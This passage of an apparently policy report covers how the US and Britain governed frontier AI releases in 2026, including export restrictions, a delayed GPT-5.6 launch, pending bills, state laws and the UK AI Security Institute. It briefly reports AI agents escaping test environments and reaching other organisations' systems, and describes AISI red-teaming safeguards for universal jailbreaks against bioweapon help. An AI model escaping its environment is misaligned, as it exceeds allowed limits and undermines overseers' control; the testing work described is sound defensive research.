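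Bessent had received the original warning, but he had also worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to re-engage the company after its dispute with the Pentagon. He had no formal authority over an export license, but he stood beside Trump at the G7 summit in June while the technical talks continued in Washington.

The official's account seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers praised both the old and the new safeguards. The researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this particular weakness fixed. If the official's account is right, CAISI had more influence over the models' return than over their removal, because people with legal power had made the return depend on satisfying its testers.

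### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). They were ONCD, which coordinates cyber policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Neither has the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

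OpenAI agreed anyway, and on June 26 it gave the model to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and ordinary customers.

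A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 Sol had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own test results partly support that description. On a test of writing attack code, the model was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

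CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public release for July 9 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

OpenAI's case helps to separate the explanations for Anthropic's. Dislike of Anthropic cannot explain why officials also delayed OpenAI, its main rival, and OpenAI did not want the delay. A sudden advance in hacking ability better explains why both companies faced restrictions in the same month, but not who imposed them or how. Officials used a legal order against Anthropic, which they distrusted, but needed only a request for OpenAI, which had just seen the order used.

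In July the administration also began to decide which organisations could join the early-access programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for cyber defenders, according to CNBC reporting summarised in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

### The August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review, and on August 3 the White House said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went through the resulting framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. They did not publish it, so the account of its contents below relies on people who attended or heard about the meetings, mostly as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

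| | June order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
| Timing of access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days before release, with a version close to the final one |
| Who is involved | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design; the NSA's director decides what is covered | Officials from various offices carry out the review |
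| Security | Calls for rules on confidentiality and insider risk | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |

"National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may cover more dangers than the order's threshold, which concerns only hacking. But the framework does not clearly define "national security risks" or "state-of-the-art", so officials can widen or narrow the review without changing the text.

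The framework also leaves out open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. An early review would be most useful for these models, because nobody can recall them later. Many of the most capable ones come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to Washington, but the exclusion also lets American developers avoid a government review by releasing their models openly.

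Smaller developers are not sure this helps them. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Companies outside the meetings also could not tell whether the review would apply to them.

Nolan takes the limits on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff could make little use of a model during its review. That would partly fill a gap in the order, which does not cover models that companies use internally. The limits may instead apply to government employees, because the order asked for protections against insiders who might leak or steal a model.

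The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official acknowledged this but said officials were still not going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. Officials had also not disclosed which trusted partners would get early access or whether foreign governments could be among them. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed these problems. There is good reason to keep test questions secret, but publishing a list of duties and deadlines would hardly help an attacker.

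### The dispute over de facto licensing

The government says companies decide for themselves. After the GPT-5.6 release, a White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to the order's ban on mandatory licensing. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, and both companies had welcomed the order.

Other officials have described the system differently. When Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler went further at the July hearing when asked what would make the next developer come forward. He said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's process.

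Because of that threat, the process is voluntary only in a narrow legal sense. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it held back a finished model that it wanted to sell, on terms it publicly disliked. This is good evidence of de facto licensing, though it comes from one short delay before the framework existed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic refused to cooperate, so the cases don't show what would have happened if one of them had.

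Federal purchasing is a less visible source of pressure. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that an agency could first favour bidders whose models have been through the review and later make the review a condition of the contract. The government's security scheme for cloud services developed in a similar way, starting as White House guidance, then becoming a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and only later becoming law. Large contractors could impose the same requirement on their suppliers, so it might reach developers that don't sell directly to the government. If Tillipman is right, the order's disclaimer could make little difference even if it is sincere.

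Some critics accept that the government needs power over releases and want Congress to create it openly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The article, from a liberal think tank, is harshly critical of Trump but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that secret rules could allow favouritism. An administration could, for example, give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

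Anthropic also wants regulation written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. This position is partly self-interested, since the law would constrain its competitors, but the law could also block Anthropic's own models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objects that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the companies can read them. Representative Lori Trahan wants to put a civilian agency in charge, where outsiders can question the process. Tillipman would have CAISI publish the standards and the NSA add what it knows about threats in a secret annex.

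Other critics want companies to be able to release models without government approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the arrangement seemed likely to become more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had tried. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, argues that criminals ignore export rules and that the government should concentrate on strengthening networks. At a meeting of G20 ministers in September, Sacks opposed any new AI regulator, saying that plenty of laws already apply.

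Both groups dislike the secrecy, but they disagree about whether any model could be dangerous enough to justify officials stopping it. The Fable case gives each some support. If much weaker models could do the same thing, the restriction deprived customers of a product and achieved little, as opponents of licensing would expect. But abandoning the voluntary review would not have prevented the restriction, because Lutnick used a law that predates the review. To prevent a repeat, Congress or the courts would have to limit how Commerce uses its export powers. A statute could still allow mistakes, but it could require the government to give its reasons and let the company contest them before a judge.

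### The Super Intelligence Force

The framework did not settle which office was in charge. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department and OSTP were still competing for influence over AI policy in September. A source described OSTP as a group of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. The White House called the report of a rift "fake news". Officials were also debating a body modelled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision.

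In early October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and comes from outside both offices. The press called him the new AI czar. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead the group. Trump said it would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.

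A president can tell departments to work together, but only Congress can give a task force legal power over private companies. The Force's influence over releases therefore has to come from its members. Bessent's department helps lead work on the benchmark. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But the NSA is also part of the Defense Department, and its director decides on the defense secretary's behalf which models are covered. Because the vice president is a member, the Force can also expect Trump to hear it out when agencies disagree.

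Clayton's appointment probably owes more to Trump's choice of person than to the influence of the intelligence agencies, though it looks like a victory for them. The June order left out ONCD's proposal to put a testing center in the office he now runs. His Senate confirmation hearing was not until July, so he did not take part in that earlier fight as director. In Trump's first term, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, and he would be a natural choice to set up a similar body for AI.

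### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their unreleased cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

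In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They did not publicly agree to pause the search for more such findings.

The NSA has good reason to want time, because a broken code would expose the networks it defends. It also breaks other countries' codes, so it might want some weaknesses left unrepaired. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would also be harder to enforce than the June restriction, because the withdrawal of a product is publicly visible, while officials would need access to a company's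 internal work to know whether its researchers had stopped.

### Who holds the decision in December 2026

The developer still legally decides when to release a model, but in practice a company with a powerful closed model needs the White House not to object. Trump can have the commerce secretary issue another export letter, the only legal tool the government has so far used to take a frontier model off the market. The NSA's director can designate a model as covered, and the Commerce Department's testers can report a serious flaw, but neither can block a release alone.

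No single office can assure a developer that it may release a model. Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to be satisfied with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic lost access to its models after a release that it thought the government had approved. When any of several reviewers can delay a release, they are likely to stop a larger number of models, both dangerous and harmless. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download are an exception. Under the August framework, the government does not ask them to submit their models first, and an export letter could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

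## Attempts by Congress and the states to assign responsibility by law

Congress could settle much of the dispute over who tests frontier models by naming an agency in a statute. Members proposed several ways to do this in 2025 and 2026, but by December 2026 none of the bills on the Commerce Department's testing center had become law. California and New York have already passed laws that make state agencies responsible for some of the companies that develop these models.

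### What a statute changes

A statute can give an agency a duty that officials cannot cancel, a claim on the budget, and some protection from a hostile administration, but how much it gives depends on the wording. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would create the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also lists activities that the center "may" carry out, so a future administration could obey the law while doing very little.

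Obernolte's narrower AI Security and Innovation Act mostly uses "shall". Its text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the center to evaluate models from American developers and foreign adversaries, and to offer developers voluntary agreements for testing cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Other provisions relate directly to what happened to the center in 2026. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy. In May, officials reportedly kept the center out of such meetings. The director could also decide whether to publish an evaluation, which would make an order to stop publishing harder to justify. But the commerce secretary appoints the director and could still privately press the director not to publish.

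The center would also work with other agencies to publish a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security. If the bill passed and Executive Order 14409 stayed in force, the government would have two definitions of an important model, the center's public one and the NSA's classified one.

The bill gives the center no regulatory power and would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gives the center to regulate the developer's related activities. This should make companies more willing to share information, but it would also make the separation between expertise and authority a matter of law. In June 2026 the center's testers reportedly helped judge whether Anthropic had repaired its models well enough to return them to the market. The clause might forbid that, depending on whether a court treated an export restriction as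 regulation and the test results as the company's information.

Some conservatives want a statute for the center too. Mahmood (2026) argued in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that Congress should authorise it partly to protect its current mission from a future Democratic administration. Within three months the Trump administration had removed the center's new director and stopped its reports, so the argument applied to Republican administrations as well.

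The protection would be limited because the bill's provisions expire after five years and no statute can make a president value an agency's advice. Congress created CISA by law, but the agency still lost many of its staff.

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred million

In Congress, an authorisation sets out what an agency may receive, and a separate appropriation provides the money. For 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center, with no guaranteed minimum, and at least $55 million for NIST's other work on measuring AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

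The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for a federal AI security center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

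Transformer gives a more specific explanation, from two people familiar with the discussions. A procedural rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Transformer also says the ceiling stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the House Science Committee's record lists Obernolte's as offered and withdrawn. The ceiling is still the best explanation for why the sponsor and the chairman both dropped an increase they publicly supported.

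Hostility to the center doesn't explain it. The committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Obernolte in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The Science Committee decides what the center should do, but another committee controls its funding. Even at $20 million, the center would have only about a quarter of the budget of Britain's AISI.

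The bill also lets the center hire at most 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Mahmood puts the highest regular federal salaries at about $250,000 and median pay for software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000, so those 15 exemptions matter in an office of about 30 people. Obernolte also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the limit.

### The other federal proposals

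Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a much larger plan in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for the center and let it charge fees to large developers and their auditors. The center could spend the fees without a further appropriation, so it would rely less on the committee that set the ceiling and more on the industry it oversees.

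The draft would turn the center into something close to a regulator. The center would license independent auditors, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one. Developers count as large if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The auditor would report every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The center could demand extra audits and refer breaches to the attorney general. Breaking the draft's transparency rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

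The draft has two weaknesses. Transformer notes that a developer would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft also treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, but nobody yet knows how to make that comparison reliably for a rare disaster. In addition, the draft contains the same ban on using developers' information to regulate them. The ban could undermine the audits if read literally, though it is probably a drafting mistake.

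The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the government more power than any other proposal. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. By contrast, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would keep the center at Commerce and have it share a testbed with the Energy Department.

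Congress has used the annual defense bill to give the Pentagon its own AI tasks. The 2026 law required a steering committee on advanced AI and a team to assess the models the department uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and may meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027. The team does not have to assess systems with fewer than 500 users a year in the department or those used solely for research, so it could miss a powerful model available to a few specialists.

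Representative Pat Harrigan filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) for the 2027 bill. It would have the Pentagon's AI office prepare for artificial general intelligence, including by planning for a national security crisis.

| Proposal | Agency named | Power given | Money authorised | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Testing center, inside NIST | Voluntary testing; no regulation | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Approved by House committee in June; not law |
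| Great American AI Act | Testing center, inside Commerce | Licensing auditors; referring breaches | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Discussion draft |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Testing center, inside NIST; Energy for research | Evaluation and voluntary standards | Center depends on appropriations | Sent to seven House committees in April; not law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | Compulsory testing before deployment | No specific sum | Introduced in Senate in 2025; not law |
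| 2026 defense law | Pentagon committee and assessment team | Policy on advanced AI; assessing the Pentagon's own systems | No dedicated budget for the committee | In force |
| Harrigan amendment to 2027 defense bill | Pentagon's AI office | Studying and planning for advanced AI | No specific sum | Filed in June |

Bills tend to assign responsibility to agencies overseen by the committees that handle them. The Science Committee oversees NIST and would keep the center there, while the armed services committees give work to the Pentagon. A broader bill needs approval from more committees. PYMNTS (2026) described the Lieu–Obernolte bill as something of a placeholder for the next Congress, since every committee with jurisdiction would have to vote on its part. The narrow bill got through committee partly because it did not need all those votes, but its limited scope also meant it could do little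 more than protect the center's existing work.

### Where the center could go

The case for Commerce still rests on its expert staff and relationships with developers. But its mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety, so Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War (the Pentagon) and State.

The Energy Department has the best claim of the three because it already runs classified tests of models for nuclear risk. But the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks, the risk that worried officials most in 2026.

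The War Department contains the NSA, but it is also a large customer that wants new models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth about accepting that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Harrigan's amendment would also direct the department to consider building artificial general intelligence itself. If it did so, it would be testing its competitors' models. The State Department could represent the center well abroad and already has a Bureau of Emerging Threats, but it has no laboratories for this work.

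A standalone agency would have no parent with conflicting aims, but it would also have no cabinet secretary to defend it and would lose easy access to NIST's measurement scientists. The AI Security and Innovation Act allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study moving the center to another part of Commerce or making it a separate agency within the department. A secretary who wanted to keep the center in place could therefore decline to commission the study. The study would not cover moving the center to another department.

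Moving the center to another department would not have solved its biggest problems in 2026, because they came from the White House, which also directs the Departments of Energy, War and State. Giving the center a guaranteed seat in meetings and a right to publish would have helped more than moving it.

### The agencies named by California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives most of the work to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires. Developers must notify the office of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control that causes injury. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report on each new model before release. Unlike Order 14409, the law also requires them to send the office summaries of the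 risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to report to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the duties closer to California's and cut the maximum fine by 90%, but also created a specialised office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

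| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Goes to court | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
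| Staff | No new AI office | The new office, which can charge developers for its costs |

New York is better placed to build technical competence because it has a dedicated office in a department that already examines companies and writes cybersecurity rules for them. But neither law requires a state agency to test models or lets one block a release. Both depend on what developers find and report. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

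The scope of both laws is wider than Washington's, however. Besides hacking, they cover models that help with biological and chemical weapons or escape their developers' control. The draft Great American AI Act uses many of California's definitions and its 15-day deadline, but would send the reports to the federal testing center.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from President Trump's tax bill. Republican lawmakers revived the idea that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but could not get it into the defense bill even with Trump's support.

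Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law. One article listed in Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* predicted that the order would fail in court. In November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

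The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered a compromise. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes preemption as part of a package that would also put existing federal programmes into law. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and could sue over breaches of the federal transparency rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Most Democrats thought the preemption too broad, which Transformer reports all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress.

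Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. If the testing center's bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again, with a Democrat chairing the Science Committee. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

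Democrats will have more say over what states get in return for any preemption, so narrower preemption with stricter federal duties now looks more likely than a simple ban on state laws. Trump can still veto such a bill. Democratic committee chairs will be able to seek information sooner, because they can subpoena officials about the center's unpublished reports and the August framework without the president's signature.

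## How Britain divides frontier AI between an institute and its regulators

British ministers promised a law on the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but had not introduced one by early December 2026. Without it, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but cannot order a developer to do anything, while the regulators that can impose large fines do not test them. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 regulators whose remits touch AI and none dedicated to it. While American agencies spent much of 2026 fighting over the same job, the usual problem in Britain has been work that no agency has to do. In December, however, the head of one of Britain's intelligence services and a Cabinet minister disagreed in public about testing.

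### From a taskforce to an institute

AISI began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to spend. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, along with a deputy national security adviser and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Security officials were therefore advising the project well over a year before it was renamed the AI Security Institute.

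In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, assigned it research and left regulation to others. The institute would study the most advanced models, both open and restricted, so that governments understood the technology before they made policy, and it would build technical tools for regulation.

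The institute still seems to have direct access to Downing Street two prime ministers after joining a department, a move that could have ended that access. On November 29, 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete (who once advised Sunak on AI) and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day, at Burnham's request.

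The letter warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. The directors were "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but thought that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

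Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI the same day. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that the letter was only one influence. Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies and to other leaders, and had said in September that AI would top the agenda of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Still, heads of government rarely read out a testing body's findings a day after receiving them.

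### The change from safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name mattered less than his instructions, because the institute's founding document already covered both safety and security. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

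AISI's scope therefore came to include slightly more on crime and less on social harms. Loss of human control remained in scope, as the November 2026 letter shows. The change to "security" has so far not reduced AISI to a cyber-defence office, which some feared in 2025.

But dropping bias from AISI's remit left a gap. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when an AI system wrongs them. The regulators responsible for these subjects cannot test a model before release. AISI can often get early access, but has instructions to look for other things.

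AISI's closest partner on cyberattacks is GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Both have expertise in hacking and could easily have become rivals, but AISI studies a model's capabilities before customers have it, while the NCSC receives reports of actual attacks. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Transformer describes the two bodies as partners, and there is no public sign of a turf fight between them, though an intelligence agency's disputes rarely become public.

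### Getting models without a right to them

Developers give AISI their models voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release, despite their promises at Bletchley Park. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

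Developers get a lot in return. The clearest public example is probably work that OpenAI described in September 2025. From May of that year, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent, and later GPT-5, from helping anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the testers versions of the models with their safeguards removed, as well as unreleased prototypes of the safeguards. It also let them read the reasoning of the program that monitored conversations, so they could see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one.

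The testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that unlock a whole class of forbidden answers. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, and others led it to retrain its monitoring software or change how it enforced its policies. The company is describing its own repairs, and it does not say how many weaknesses remained. But it specifies what the testers received and what changed, which makes its account better evidence than a general statement that AISI helped.

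An outsider attacking the finished product would have had much more trouble finding the same flaws. Developers that want to find flaws in their products before criminals do therefore have a strong reason to cooperate. Some may also think that cooperating makes a British law less likely.

None of this obliges a company to give AISI its next model, to provide it early enough for testing, or to delay a launch because of what AISI finds. AISI can test open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 without an agreement, but only after their release. Developers may also control what the public learns. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator, but his complaint is relevant to AISI because a tester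 that depends on a company's goodwill is less able to contest redactions.

### What four regulators can compel

In March 2023, a month before it announced the taskforce, the government decided against creating a new AI regulator. A white paper set out five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them using powers they already had. The table shows those powers for the four regulators with the most obvious connection to AI companies. Where it gives two figures for a fine, the higher applies.

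| Regulator | What it can demand or order | Maximum fine | When it can reach a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Information; inspections; an end to unlawful use of personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | When the developer trains on or handles personal data |
| Ofcom (communications) | Information; expert reports; safety measures; with a court's approval, restrictions on access to a service | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | When its service falls under the Online Safety Act |
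| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Information; an end to misleading or anticompetitive practices; conditions on mergers | 10% of worldwide turnover | When it misleads consumers, abuses market power or merges |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Information; independent reviews; limits on a firm's business | No fixed limit | Mainly when a financial firm uses its model |

These are serious powers, and the fines are far larger than the $1 million or so in the California and New York laws. But every entry in the last column depends on something the company does with data, content, customers or money. The existence of a model that could help design a pathogen would not by itself trigger any of these powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says that British law applies mainly when somebody uses AI, so responsibility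 falls on users more than on designers. The regulators cannot test a system before its release, or block the release if they think the risk is unacceptable.

The ICO comes closest to an exception. Before a company starts processing personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must assess that risk in writing. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the ICO, which has up to 14 weeks to respond and can forbid the processing. In principle this could delay a launch. But the company decides whether its own risks are high enough to require consultation, and the assessment is about risks from the use of personal data, so it could leave out other dangers, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent.

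The ICO has also tended to act late. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI in early 2023, using OpenAI's technology. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, many of them children. This led Snap to write a better assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024, more than a year after the launch. My AI stayed available throughout that time.

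When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and reached other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the ICO said it was "monitoring developments closely". It could investigate any leak of personal data, but has no general responsibility for escaped agents. ITPro notes that the ICO had just proposed temporarily exempting innovators from parts of data protection law, so it had little interest in becoming stricter with AI companies.

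The financial regulators have faced more direct criticism. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused them of a "wait-and-see approach", according to *AI in financial services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW. The committee wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run AI-specific stress tests, and the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI (BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*). Such a test examines whether banks could cope with a market shock caused by automated systems. It does not examine the models themselves, so a bank could pass while using one with dangerous abilities in chemistry.

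The CMA has examined frontier developers closely as businesses. It spent more than a year considering whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, a review that did not cover what OpenAI's models could do, and decided in March 2025 that it had no grounds to investigate further.

### A chatbot that gives dangerous help

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot in Britain, and within a week it gives a user workable instructions for making a nerve agent. AISI might have tested the model beforehand and found the weakness. It could then have warned the developer and perhaps the security services, but the developer could have launched anyway, and no regulator could have stopped the launch.

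Ofcom would have the best claim to act afterwards, though that would depend on how the product works. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that let users share content with each other and services that search several websites, and Ofcom has said that a chatbot can be either. If this one had found the instructions by searching the web, or let users share its answers with each other inside the service, the company would have had to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Instructions for a chemical weapon could well be illegal under terrorism law.

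If the chatbot had composed the answer privately from what it learned in training, the Act as Parliament originally passed it would not have applied. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this loophole by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That strengthens Ofcom's position, but Ofcom still regulates content. It judges whether a provider has reasonable systems for keeping illegal material off a service, and one terrible answer doesn't prove that the systems were inadequate. An investigation would also take months, and the user would already have the instructions.

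The other regulators could act only if the facts were different. The CMA could act if the company had advertised the chatbot as incapable of giving such help, because that would mislead consumers. The ICO would have a case if the answer had contained personal data, such as a chemist's home address. The FCA would have a role only if a financial firm had put the same model in its app and customers had started receiving seriously harmful advice. Even then, it would pursue the firm first. The police could arrest the user if they learned of the exchange.

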